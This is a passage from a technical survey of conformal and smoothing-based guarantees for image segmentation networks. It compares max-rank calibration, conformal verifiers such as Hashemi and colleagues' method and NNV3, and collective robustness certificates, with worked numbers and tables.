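*Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation* (2024) applies this idea to whole masks and notes that the maximum is a common tool for multiple testing in imaging. In its simplest form, the method finds the highest network score outside the true region of each calibration image. It calibrates a threshold from these maxima and marks the pixels in a new image that score above it. With the chosen probability, every marked pixel belongs to the true region. A second threshold, calibrated from the lowest scores inside the true regions, gives an outer set that contains the whole region.

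One bad pixel per image can greatly shrink the marked region. Suppose a fifth of the calibration images each have a single background pixel with a score of 0.99. At ε = 0.1, the threshold must then be at least 0.99, and the marked region on a new image may shrink to almost nothing.

### How the cost reappears as width

The largest of many errors tends to grow as outputs are added, so a joint guarantee can still be costly even if it needs few calibration examples. Suppose every error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that there are enough examples to place the threshold accurately. For N independent outputs and 90% joint coverage, the half-width q of each interval solves

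(2Φ(q) − 1)^N = 0.9.

| Outputs N | Maximum score, independent outputs | Bonferroni | Maximum score, fully dependent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 3.29 | 1.645 |
| 10,000 | 4.41 | 4.42 | 1.645 |
| 2,097,152 | 5.45 | 5.46 | 1.645 |

If the outputs are independent, using the maximum score makes the intervals for a Cityscapes image less than 0.2% narrower than Bonferroni's correction. If the outputs are fully dependent, all the errors are the same size, so the largest equals any other and the intervals are no wider than for a single output. The reduction in width therefore comes from dependence. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent blocks of identical pixels, the half-width would be 3.88. The user doesn't need to know about the blocks, because the calibration maxima already reflect them.

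The scales matter as much as the dependence, because an unscaled maximum widens every interval to fit the output with the largest errors. Without scales, the example above would have a threshold of 17 for all three outputs, although the error at A never exceeded 2.1.

Dividing by a typical error does not fully solve this, because outputs with the same typical error can differ in how often they have extreme errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,097,152 independent outputs have Laplace-distributed errors, with the same standard deviation as the rest but a heavier tail. These outputs make up 0.05% of the image, yet they raise the half-width for every output from 5.45 to about 6.5.

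### Max-rank

Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2025), in *Max-Rank*, avoid the choice of scales by comparing ranks instead of errors. Their method works as follows:

1. Arrange the calibration errors in a table with one row per example and one column per output.
2. Within each column, replace every error with its rank, from 1 for the smallest to m for the largest.
3. In each row, keep only the largest rank.
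4. Sort these largest ranks and take the one at position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Call it r.
5. For each output, use the r-th smallest error in its column as the threshold.

In the example, the largest ranks in order are 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The eighth is 8, so each output's threshold is the eighth smallest error in its column, which is 1.6 for A, 3.0 for B and 17 for C. The thresholds for A and B are slightly lower than with the maximum score. Dependence helps because examples 5 and 8 have the highest errors at all three outputs. If the highest errors had occurred in three different rows, r would have been 9.

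The method comes from two procedures that Westfall and Young published in 1993. Their max-T procedure repeatedly resamples the data in a way that removes any real effect, recalculates all the test statistics and records the largest. An observed statistic is significant only if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima. Each resample keeps the outputs together, so the maxima reflect any dependence between them. The min-P procedure records the smallest p-value instead, so that tests with different scales can be compared.

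In conformal prediction, the calibration examples replace the resampled data, so an unscaled maximum score corresponds to max-T, and max-rank is a form of min-P. Timans and colleagues point out that researchers had used the largest score in several earlier conformal papers without recognising this connection.

They compared seven ways of predicting several numbers at once, with a target of 90% joint coverage. Šidák's correction uses the slightly higher level that independent tests allow. The other two rivals use copulas, which are functions that describe how outputs vary together, separately from how each varies on its own. The Gumbel copula summarises the dependence in a single parameter θ and in effect replaces the number of outputs N with N^(1/θ). The empirical copula instead tries a grid of levels for the individual outputs and picks the least strict one at which enough calibration examples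 satisfy all the limits together. The table gives the average interval width, with the joint coverage in brackets:

| Correction | Website traffic, 3 outputs | River flow, 8 outputs | Product prices, 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 (83%) | 1.88 (50%) | 244 (50%) |
| Bonferroni | 46.7 (95%) | 7.18 (92%) | 794 (96%) |
| Šidák | 46.7 (95%) | 6.98 (92%) | 794 (96%) |
| Gumbel copula | 30.2 (90%) | 6.55 (91%) | 698 (94%) |
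| Empirical copula | 34.4 (92%) | 6.32 (91%) | 579 (91%) |
| Unscaled maximum | 53.8 (91%) | 6.76 (90%) | 582 (90%) |
| Max-rank | 32.3 (91%) | 6.08 (90%) | 564 (90%) |

Max-rank gave intervals 15% to 31% narrower than Bonferroni's correction. The outputs were clearly dependent, because joint coverage without correction was 50%, whereas 16 independent outputs would have given about 19%. On the website data, the unscaled maximum gave wider intervals than even Bonferroni's correction but covered fewer of the test examples.

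Šidák's correction matched Bonferroni's exactly on two of the datasets. A conformal threshold has to be one of the calibration scores, and with 20% of the data used for calibration, both corrections selected the same score on those datasets. The empirical copula and max-rank methods are meant to find essentially the same level, so their results probably differ because the copula method searches only a limited grid of levels.

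Max-rank also gave the narrowest intervals for the four coordinates of the boxes that an object detector draws around objects in street scenes. It took about three seconds per trial, while the two copulas took 18 and 63 seconds. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) used max-rank in a fuller system for this task. The one-sided limits from the system's simplest version were 2% to 5% tighter than those from an earlier conformal method. However, they covered 88% to 89% of objects, compared with 90% to 92% for the earlier method, so lower coverage may explain some of the difference in width.

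### Does max-rank keep the joint guarantee?

Timans and colleagues state that max-rank ensures valid joint coverage, but their proof for the conformal setting shows only that each output's interval is at least as wide as it would be without a correction. This guarantees coverage for each output separately, but not for all of them together.

In the small example, max-rank can fail to give the joint guarantee because it can never set a threshold above the largest of the nine errors in a column. A new error exceeds that largest error with probability 1/10, so if the three outputs were independent, all three limits would hold with probability at most 0.9³ = 72.9%, below the 80% target. The maximum score keeps its guarantee because a large error at one output can raise the threshold for the others.

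In their simulations with 100,000 examples and up to 20 outputs, max-rank kept the family-wise error rate at the intended 5% for every strength of correlation, while Bonferroni's rate fell towards zero as the correlation grew. With fewer examples, max-rank's error rate could exceed 5%. Roughly 100 examples per output were enough when the outputs were independent, and correlated outputs needed fewer.

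At 100 examples per output, a Cityscapes image would need 210 million examples, five times the 42 million that separate thresholds require at the same error rate. A real mask would need fewer because its pixels are dependent, but nobody knows how many fewer. A user could restore the guarantee by calculating the ranks from one set of examples and calibrating the largest rank on another, but the intervals could then be infinitely wide if there are few examples.

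### Why segmentation methods did not resample

Fischer and colleagues considered resampling methods generally infeasible for large N. One obstacle is the amount of computation. A Westfall–Young procedure needs at least about 1,000 resamples to test at α = 0.001. With 100 noisy copies of a Cityscapes image, each resample means recounting 210 million votes, for a total of 210 billion. The procedure also has to store every vote, while SegCertify needs only a running count for each pixel.

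Faster hardware would help with the counting, but it wouldn't supply the resampled data that Westfall and Young's procedures need, in which there is no real effect. In a comparison of two groups of patients, shuffling the group labels produces such data, but SegCertify's test has no group labels to shuffle. The test calculates how likely the observed votes would be if the winning class had a share of only 0.75. If all 100 copies voted for road, every resample of those votes is also unanimous, so the resamples can't be used to estimate how the votes would vary at a share of 0.75.

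The possible gain from such a method is also limited. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, even a perfect correction for dependence could lower the requirement only from 98 votes to 89, the number needed for a single label.

Conformal methods avoid the second difficulty because each calibration example already shows the errors the prediction system makes when working as usual. Storage can still be a problem. For 1,000 calibration images at Cityscapes resolution, max-rank requires storing about 2.1 billion errors, or 8 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the maximum score requires only one number per image.

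### Boxes and other shapes

A threshold on the largest scaled error produces a box, which gives each output its own interval and allows every combination of values within those intervals. Many of those combinations may be very unlikely. Suppose two normal errors with standard deviation 1 have a correlation of 0.95. An ellipse that follows the correlation contains 90% of the pairs in an area of 4.5. A square box needs an area of at least 10.8 to contain as many, because each interval must reach at least 1.645 on both sides to contain its own error 90% of the time. Most of the extra area lies in the two corners where one error is large and positive and the other is large and negative.

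Using dependence to set the widths doesn't remove these corners. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that copula methods also produce boxes. Density-based methods avoid boxes by using a different score, the negative of the estimated probability density at the true value. The region then contains every combination of values whose density is above the threshold, so it can be curved or split into several pieces.

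Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025) compared these shapes on medical images in *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction*. Each region was meant to contain the true position of a landmark, such as the tip of a tooth root, 95% of the time. Their density-based method divides the image into cells, estimates a probability for each cell and interpolates between them. They calibrated on about 100 images per dataset.

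| Region | Mean area, X-rays (mm²) | Median area, X-rays (mm²) | Coverage, X-rays | Median volume, CT scans (mm³) | Coverage, CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, Bonferroni | 55.3 | 14.6 | 95.5% | 542 | 97.4% |
| Box, maximum score | 45.0 | 11.5 | 93.4% | 483 | 95.4% |
| Ellipse or ellipsoid | 15.8 | 9.8 | 94.6% | 73 | 95.0% |
| Density-based | 12.1 | 9.0 | 94.6% | 51 | 93.2% |

The maximum score reduced the median size by 21% on X-rays and 11% on CT scans compared with Bonferroni's correction. Changing the shape made a much larger difference on the CT scans, where the median ellipsoid was less than a sixth of the size of the median box.

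Jonkers and colleagues attribute the large boxes partly to conservative calibration but mainly to their shape. Unused corners alone probably don't explain the gap on CT scans, because for three independent normal errors, a 95% box has only 19% more volume than a 95% ball. The rest of the gap must come from strong dependence between the coordinates or from poor estimates of scale. The maximum-score boxes had a mean volume of 28 litres, several times the size of a human head, probably because a few images had enormous estimated scales.

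Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*, found smaller differences in an artificial example with two outputs and 80% coverage. The median area of the region was 8.5 with the maximum score and 8.8 with a copula method, both of which produce boxes, and 7.0 and 6.8 with two density-based methods. They also tested nine methods on 13 real datasets with 2 to 16 outputs, and the two box methods again gave larger regions than the density-based ones. But the boxes were among the fastest to compute, while methods that draw samples from a model of the outputs typically took 100 to 200 times as long.

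Volume comparisons become harder to interpret as outputs are added. In *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2022) predicted the next state of seven simulated systems, mostly robots. Boxes with Bonferroni's correction covered 93% to 96% of the test examples instead of the intended 90%. Rescaling each box by one calibrated factor, which amounts to using a scaled maximum score, brought coverage close to 90% and made the boxes 2.4 to about 5,000 times smaller in volume. Also adjusting the relative widths of the boxes' sides reduced the volume further.

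Volume multiplies the widths of all the outputs together, so a factor of 5,000 can come from a tiny difference in each width. With 2,097,152 outputs, making every interval 0.001% narrower would reduce the volume by a factor of more than a billion, though a user of the mask would notice no difference.

For segmentation, the width of each interval matters more than the volume of the region. A pixel keeps its label if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for every other class, and a box lets a user check this one pixel at a time. *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* also argues that joint intervals are the most natural way to communicate uncertainty in many practical settings. A density-based region could be much smaller, but it would require modelling how millions of outputs vary together. The largest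 output that Dheur and colleagues tested was a 32 × 32 colour image with 3,072 values, and a Cityscapes mask has about 680 times that many pixels.

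## What do conformal verifiers of segmentation networks guarantee?

Hashemi and colleagues verify segmentation networks with one conformal test of the largest scaled error across the network's logits, the scores it gives every class at every pixel before choosing the highest. A single threshold covers all 2,490,368 logits of their Cityscapes network. The guarantee does not weaken as the output grows, but it applies to randomly drawn perturbations of one image and offers little assurance against attacks.

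### From perturbed copies to pixel marks

The user starts with an image, a set of allowed perturbations and a distribution for drawing from that set. The set can be a ball around the image or a family of changes, such as darkening chosen pixels by varying amounts. The basic method, which Hashemi and colleagues call naive, has five steps:

1. Draw t perturbed copies for training and run the network on each. For every logit k, record the average value cₖ and the largest distance sₖ from that average.
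2. Draw m fresh copies from the stated distribution and give each one the score S, the largest value of |yₖ − cₖ|/sₖ over all logits, where yₖ is the value of logit k.
3. Sort the m scores and take one of the highest as the threshold q.
4. Give each logit the interval from cₖ − q·sₖ to cₖ + q·sₖ. Together, these intervals form a box of possible outputs.
5. At each pixel, find the class whose interval has the highest lower end. If this lower end is not above the upper ends of all the other classes, mark the pixel unknown. Otherwise that class wins throughout the box, and the pixel is robust if the class matches the original label and non-robust if it does not.

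Here are three made-up pixels that the network labels road on the original image:

| Road | Pavement | Car | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 5.0 | 1.0 to 2.5 | −2.0 to 0.0 | Robust |
| 2.0 to 3.5 | 3.0 to 4.2 | −1.0 to 0.5 | Unknown |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 | −1.0 to 0.0 | Non-robust |

A pixel is non-robust if every perturbation in the set changes its label, which is a stricter condition than the name suggests. A ball around the image contains the image itself, so no pixel can meet the condition for that set. Marking pixels as non-robust is useful for sets that exclude the original image, such as those in which every chosen pixel becomes darker.

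All the marks depend on a single event, which is that the logits of a new copy lie inside the box. Whenever this happens, every pixel marked robust keeps its label and every pixel marked non-robust changes its label. The user can therefore pick out the certified pixels after seeing the box, without correcting for the choice. Hashemi and colleagues warn against dividing the output into parts and calibrating a box for each, because the user would then need a union bound to combine the separate guarantees.

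### The two-level guarantee

The guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence, because the box depends on which calibration samples are drawn. Coverage is the share of new perturbations whose logits all fall inside the box.

Suppose q is the second-largest of the m scores. Let u be the value that a new score exceeds with probability exactly ε. Coverage falls below 1 − ε only if q is below u, which requires at most one calibration score to be above u. Each score exceeds u independently with probability ε, so

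P(coverage < 1 − ε) = (1 − ε)ᵐ + mε(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻¹.

The first term is the chance that no score exceeds u, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. This is the Beta formula from the first section with ℓ = m − 1. For m = 8,000 and ε = 0.001, the terms are 0.0003 and 0.0027, so coverage is at least 99.9% with confidence 0.997.

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. Each perturbed copy contributes one score, whether it has two logits or eight million, and the Beta distribution describes the score's coverage in both cases.

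For the same m and ε, the usual conformal rank selects the eighth-largest score, which gives only about 55% confidence that coverage reaches 99.9%. Using the largest score would raise the confidence to 99.97%, but the box would depend entirely on the most extreme copy.

Hashemi and colleagues checked the calculation on a network with 60 hidden layers and two outputs. They used 200,000 calibration draws and the third-largest score, which gives coverage of 99.99% with confidence above 0.999999. Among a million new draws, 13 fell outside the box. The formula predicts 15 on average, so the box was about as large as its calibration required. Because the network had only two outputs, the test could not show how the box grows with mask size.

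### Two ways to shrink the box

A box that covers millions of logits has to allow for the most extreme of them. Suppose the user draws 460 training copies, about half of the 921 calibration copies in the Cityscapes experiment. A new copy then exceeds the training range at roughly one logit in 461, or about 5,400 of the 2.5 million. The threshold q therefore usually has to be above 1, which widens every interval beyond its training range.

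Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues presented a first refinement at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. It uses a surrogate, a small network that imitates the large one on the perturbed images. NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the group's verification toolbox, describes the steps:

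1. Train the surrogate on perturbed copies.
2. Calculate its reachable set, which contains its outputs for all allowed perturbations. The surrogate is small enough for formal verification to do this with certainty.
3. Calibrate a box for the differences between the two networks' outputs, exactly as in the naive method.
4. Enlarge the reachable set by this box in every direction.

The large network's output is the surrogate's output plus the difference between the two. The surrogate's output always lies in the reachable set, and the difference lies in the box with the calibrated coverage, so the large network's output lies in the enlarged set with at least that coverage. This holds even for a bad surrogate, but the differences, and therefore the box, are then large.

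A network that outputs millions of logits is hard to train, so the surrogate predicts far fewer numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the training outputs vary most, and the surrogate predicts only the position along each one. Any variation outside these directions counts as error and widens the box. The surrogate takes the amount of each allowed change as input, and when there are very many allowed changes, NNV uses the naive method instead.

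The later method of Hashemi and colleagues replaces the small network with a "clipping block", which moves the large network's output to the nearest point in the convex hull of the training outputs (the set of all their weighted averages). The clipped output is always in the hull, so the reachable set is known without analyzing a network, however many kinds of change the user allows. The calibrated box then only has to cover how far clipping moves each logit.

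The clipping block also needs PCA, because finding the nearest point is an optimisation problem and 4,000 training outputs for the largest network in Hashemi and colleagues' experiments would occupy 133 gigabytes at four bytes per logit. The block therefore clips in the reduced space and converts the result back into logits. It chooses the point that minimises the largest single error, which a linear programme can find. Minimising the squared distance instead ran out of memory on a machine with 540 gigabytes, even for the network with the fewest outputs.

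To mark the pixels, they again reduce the enlarged set to one interval per logit:

cₖ + lₖ − wₖ ≤ yₖ ≤ cₖ + uₖ + wₖ.

Here lₖ and uₖ are the lowest and highest values of the logit among the training outputs after PCA, cₖ is now the average clipping error, and wₖ is the calibrated allowance around it. These intervals are correct, but the separate formula that Hashemi and colleagues give for the box describes a simplex, which is much smaller and would not support the guarantee.

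Reducing the set to intervals loses information about how the class scores vary together. Suppose road and pavement score 5 and 3 in one training output and 3 and 1 in another. Their intervals are 3 to 5 and 1 to 3, which overlap after any enlargement, so the pixel is marked unknown. Yet road leads by 2 in both outputs and in every weighted average of them. If the box allows an error of 0.4 in each logit, road still leads by at least 1.2 and the pixel is robust. A program could detect this by comparing the two classes within each training output, because the smallest lead in a convex hull occurs at one of the outputs that define it.

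Another option is to calibrate the leads directly. The score of a perturbed copy would be the largest scaled fall in any pixel's lead over the highest other logit, and a pixel would be robust if its original lead exceeded its allowance. This needs one number per pixel instead of one per logit and ignores changes that raise or lower all of a pixel's logits equally. It would have the same two-level guarantee but could not identify non-robust pixels.

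### Results on large networks

Hashemi and colleagues tested their verifier on chest X-rays, retinal scans from OCTA-500, and street scenes from CamVid and Cityscapes. All four experiments used the second-largest score as the threshold.

| Images | Output | Logits | Network parameters | Calibration copies | Coverage | Confidence | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 512 × 512 × 1 | 262,144 | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 5.6 minutes |
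| OCTA-500 | 304 × 304 × 1 | 92,416 | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid | 720 × 960 × 12 | 8,294,400 | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 18.3 minutes |
| Cityscapes | 256 × 512 × 19 | 2,490,368 | 65.9 million | 921 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 3.5 minutes |

The Cityscapes run used the naive method, and the other runs used clipping. The confidence for Cityscapes comes from the formula and is higher than the 0.997 that Hashemi and colleagues report.

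Runtime doesn't depend only on the number of logits, since the retinal scans took longer than the X-rays despite having about a third as many. On the same hardware, two formal verifiers, α,β-CROWN and an earlier method from the NNV toolbox, ran out of memory on the first three networks. The conformal method could therefore give a guarantee for networks and perturbations of this size when these tools did not.

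The perturbations included ℓ₂ balls around the whole image and a darkening attack on randomly chosen bright pixels. In the largest CamVid example, the attack could darken about 41,500 pixels (6% of the image) by a separate amount in each colour channel, giving more than 124,000 independent amounts.

The confidence applies to one image at a time. Hashemi and colleagues average their results over 200 images, each calibrated separately, and the expected number of calibrations that fall short of 99.9% coverage is about 0.6. One such failure would hardly change the average. But the chance of at least one is at most 60% by the union bound, and 45% if the calibrations are independent, so a claim that all 200 boxes reach the stated coverage would have little support.

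Hashemi and colleagues measured how much larger the set is than it needs to be by drawing about a million further perturbations of one CamVid image and recording the range of each logit. The ranges added up to 53% of the total width of the calculated intervals, so the intervals were almost twice as wide overall as the outputs they had to contain. They did this for only one image because a million network runs take a lot of computation.

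About three draws in a million fell outside the intervals. Hashemi and colleagues consider any figure above zero a promising sign that the intervals are not too wide. But about 250 draws in a million should score above a threshold set at the second-largest of 8,000 scores. If the intervals missed every draw that scored above the threshold, the chance of seeing three or fewer misses would be less than one in 1,000, so the intervals must cover many of these draws.

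The enlargement step explains this. A clipping error larger than its allowance takes a logit outside its interval only if the clipped value is also near the end of its range. For most logits, the clipped value is somewhere in the middle, so the interval still contains the logit despite the error. The extra coverage is harmless in itself, but it means the intervals could have been narrower, which would leave fewer pixels unknown.

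### The comparison on Cityscapes

Hashemi and colleagues compared their unknown pixels with the abstentions that Anani and colleagues reported for SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify. They used the same type of network and the same radii, and averaged their results over 200 images. In their table, they credit SegCertify to Fiacchini and Alamo, who wrote about linear control systems, but the method is by Fischer and colleagues.

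| Noise σ in smoothing | Threshold τ | Radius | SegCertify, uncertified | AdaptiveCertify, uncertified | Conformal, uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 14% | 10% | 0.068% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 22% | 18% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

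With the naive box, the conformal method left 84 to 99 of the 131,072 pixels uncertified. The refined version gave about the same results but took longer. Because these results came from the naive box, the refinements do not explain the difference from smoothing.

Most of the difference probably comes from the amount of noise. A perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.82 is spread over all 6,291,456 colour values of a Cityscapes image, so it typically changes each value by about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than a tenth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image file, which already rounds each value by up to half a level. The smoothing run in the same row added noise of 0.5 to each value, about 1,500 times as much, and abstained where the labels varied under that noise.

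The conformal figures also hardly depend on the radius. Making it almost five times larger added only about 15 uncertified pixels per image. If pixels went uncertified only because their lead was small, a box five times wider should leave many more uncertified, so something else may explain most of the 84 at the smallest radius.

Uniform draws are also much less harmful than a chosen attack of the same length. Suppose that, within the ball, the lead of a pixel's top class over the runner-up changes linearly with the perturbation. An attacker can choose the direction that reduces the lead fastest, while a random perturbation lies almost entirely in directions that don't affect it. In D dimensions, the random change in the lead has a standard deviation √D times smaller than the largest change an attacker can cause. For a Cityscapes image, √D is about 2,500. A pixel whose lead is six of these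 standard deviations would almost never change under random draws, but an attack of the same length could overturn a lead more than 400 times larger. Real networks are not linear, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

Fischer and colleagues illustrate a successful attack with a perturbation of length 0.16, which would fit inside even the smallest ball in the table. A conformal result of 99.94% robust pixels does not rule out such an attack, because successful attacks can make up far less than 1% of the ball.

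Even random perturbations have almost no influence on the result if they are well below the maximum length. In so many dimensions, about 99.8% of a ball's volume lies within a millionth of the radius from its surface. Nearly every calibration draw therefore has almost the full length, and perturbations half as long could all be harmful without affecting the coverage. Few networks are likely to fail in this way, but the guarantee alone does not rule it out.

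The conformal result also covers a smaller mask, the network's 256 × 512 output, whereas SegCertify certified the full 1024 × 2048 mask in the experiments by Fischer and colleagues. If software enlarges the logits by averaging neighbouring values, a full-size pixel between robust cells with the same label keeps that label. Pixels between cells with different labels, which lie along the borders of objects, would need a further check.

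Smoothing cannot replace the conformal guarantee because it certifies the smoothed model, not the network that the user runs. According to NNV's documentation, a smoothing certificate would apply to the base model only if no noise were added, and its radius would then be zero. The conformal guarantee is the relevant one for a user who expects random disturbances and wants to run the network once per image.

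Each image still needs its own full calibration. The user also needs the undisturbed image, because the box describes random changes to the image it is centred on. If a camera delivers an image that is already disturbed, a box around that image covers further disturbances but does not show what the label would have been without the existing one.

### Could calibration cover other distributions?

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing covers the worst perturbation in the ball while their method assumes a distribution, but they call the guarantees only "slightly" different. As an extension, they propose robust conformal inference, which uses a stricter threshold so that coverage also holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution.

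The technique suits cases where the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh study physical systems that they can sample only through a simulator, which may behave differently from the real system.

The extension cannot turn a guarantee about random draws into one about attacks. Total variation, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the real distribution is within a distance ρ of the calibrated one, the miscoverage can rise by up to ρ. To keep it at ε, the user has to calibrate at ε − ρ, which is possible only if ρ is smaller than ε. In the Cityscapes experiment, coverage is 99%, so ρ would have to be less than 0.01. An attacker who always uses the same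 perturbation produces a distribution at a distance of 1 from a uniform one, the greatest possible.

A user who knows more about the likely disturbances can instead draw the calibration copies from a distribution that reflects them. For a camera, these could include realistic sensor noise, blur and lighting changes. The formula for coverage and confidence stays the same, and the result would be more meaningful than one based on changes smaller than a rounding error.

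### The probabilistic mode of NNV3

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, a general verification tool for MATLAB that now includes the method. Most of NNV calculates sets that are certain to contain every possible output, and the probabilistic mode is for networks too large for that. According to NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup*, the mode's default targets for coverage and confidence are both 0.99, and the user can choose a linear model or a small ReLU network as the surrogate. By the formula above, about 660 calibration copies would be enough to meet the default targets with the second-largest score as the threshold.

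Tumlin and colleagues raised both levels to 0.999 and used 9,230 copies, the minimum the formula requires for the second-largest score. They tested TinyYOLO, an object detector from a 2023 verification competition, with perturbations of up to one brightness level. The tool first searches randomly for a perturbation that violates the required property. It then builds the conformal set and checks whether any output in it violates the property.

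| Property | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 132 seconds | Holds |
| 277 | 112 seconds | Holds |
| 356 | 111 seconds | Holds |

Tumlin and colleagues chose the three properties at random from the competition's 72 and call the experiment a feasibility demonstration. Three successes out of three are weak evidence about the other 69. If the tool could verify only 28 of the 72, it would still have a 5% chance of verifying all three chosen at random.

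Output size is also a practical limit, although it does not affect the number of copies. The enlarged set needs more memory as the number of outputs grows, and the tool must solve another linear programme for each condition on the output.

The tool represents the conformal set in the same way as sets that are certain to contain every output, so the same routine checks both and returns "UNSAT" when it finds no violation. Tumlin and colleagues warn that the meaning of this verdict depends on which kind of set was checked. The conformal set "may omit the outputs of some inputs", and any analysis that includes a conformal step is only as certain as that step. A user who sees only the verdict could mistake a statement about 99.9% of random draws for a proof about every perturbation.

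## Can all pixels be certified against one shared perturbation?

A count of certified pixels can understate how robust a mask is, even if every certificate holds with certainty. Suppose an attacker can use perturbations up to a length of 0.25, and 1,000 pixels have certified radii below that. The usual count excludes all 1,000, but there may be no single perturbation that changes them all. A perturbation that changes a label from road to pavement at the left edge of the image may not change the label of a pedestrian at the right edge.

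This pessimism is separate from the union bound, which allows for false certificates caused by unlucky noise. Here all the certificates can be true, and the count is still too low because it lets the attacker use a different perturbation for each pixel. For perturbations δ no longer than ε,

number of pixels stable under every δ ≤ smallest number of pixels stable under any single δ.

In this section, ε is the attacker's budget, not the miscoverage. For a mask with only two pixels, A and B, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 if one perturbation changes only A, another changes only B, and none changes both.

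*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) gave the first method for bounding the right side. A collective certificate guarantees that at least a stated number of predictions survive any allowed perturbation, but does not identify which ones. It offers nothing extra to a user who needs the whole mask to stay the same, because an attacker who wants to change only one pixel can spend the entire budget on the weakest one. The two sides therefore equal N for exactly the same budgets.

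### Why separate radii are not enough

If a user knows only a certified radius for each pixel, the collective count is no better than the separate one. A perturbation of length ε lies outside every certified ball with a radius smaller than ε, so the certificates don't rule out that it changes all of those pixels at once. SegCertify's certificates give only a radius. A better count needs information about where in the image each pixel is vulnerable.

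*Collective Robustness Certificates* uses each prediction's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it. In many networks that label the nodes of a graph, a node's label depends only on nodes a few links away, so an attacker who wants to change labels in distant parts of the graph has to divide a limited budget between them. By accounting for this, Schuchardt and colleagues raised the average number of feature changes they could certify from 7 to 351 on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations.

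The same reasoning applies to images. Suppose two pixels in opposite corners have separate receptive fields, and changing either takes a perturbation of length 0.2 within its own field. Changing both takes √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, so an attacker limited to a perturbation of length 0.25 can change either pixel but not both.

Many segmentation networks have larger receptive fields, so each label can depend on the entire image, even if nearby pixels matter most. The original collective certificate then guarantees the same number of pixels as certifying each pixel separately.

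### Localized smoothing

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, extended the idea to networks that are only approximately local. Their method smooths different parts of the mask with different noise:

1. Divide the image into a grid of cells.
2. For each cell, make noisy copies of the whole image with light noise inside the cell and heavier noise further away.
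3. Run the network on these copies, keep only the part of each mask that belongs to the cell, and take a majority vote at each pixel.
4. Join the parts into a full mask.

Heavy noise in distant cells does little harm to the label if the network relies mostly on nearby pixels, and it makes the vote very resistant to perturbations there. Let σᵢg be the noise level in cell g when the method labels pixel i, let pᵢ be the winning class's share of the votes, and let b_g be the squared length of the part of the perturbation that falls in cell g. The label of pixel i cannot change as long as

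Σ_g b_g/σᵢg² < Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)².

If the noise is the same everywhere, this reduces to the usual condition ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). If the noise varies, the certified region is an ellipsoid that is narrow near the pixel and wide elsewhere.

An optimisation program then looks for the most damaging way to divide the budget. It gives each pixel a variable tᵢ, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its certificate and 0 if it loses it, and solves

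minimise t₁ + … + t_N, subject to Σ_g b_g ≤ ε² and Σ_g b_g/σᵢg² ≥ (1 − tᵢ)Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)² for every pixel i.

The second condition lets tᵢ be 0 only if the perturbation is strong enough in the right places to break pixel i's certificate. The minimum is a lower bound on the number of pixels that keep their predictions under any single perturbation.

Consider an image with two halves, in which every pixel has p = 0.9. The noise has σ = 0.2 in a pixel's own half and σ = 1 in the other. A perturbation confined to a pixel's own half breaks its certificate at a length of 0.26. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can therefore break any certificate in the image, and separate counting certifies nothing. But breaking the certificates in both halves at once requires

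25b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1.64 and b₁ + 25b₂ ≥ 1.64.

Adding the two conditions gives b₁ + b₂ ≥ 0.126, which is a length of at least 0.355. The attacker has to choose one half, so at least 50% of the pixels keep their labels.

Programs with yes-or-no variables are slow to solve at this scale, so Schuchardt and colleagues let each tᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an ordinary linear program. The guarantee remains valid but is weaker, because the attacker can now partially break a certificate. In the example, it falls from 50% of the pixels to 29%. They also round Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)² down to a limited set of values, so that pixels in the same cell can share variables and the program's size no longer depends on the mask's size.

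### What localized smoothing costs

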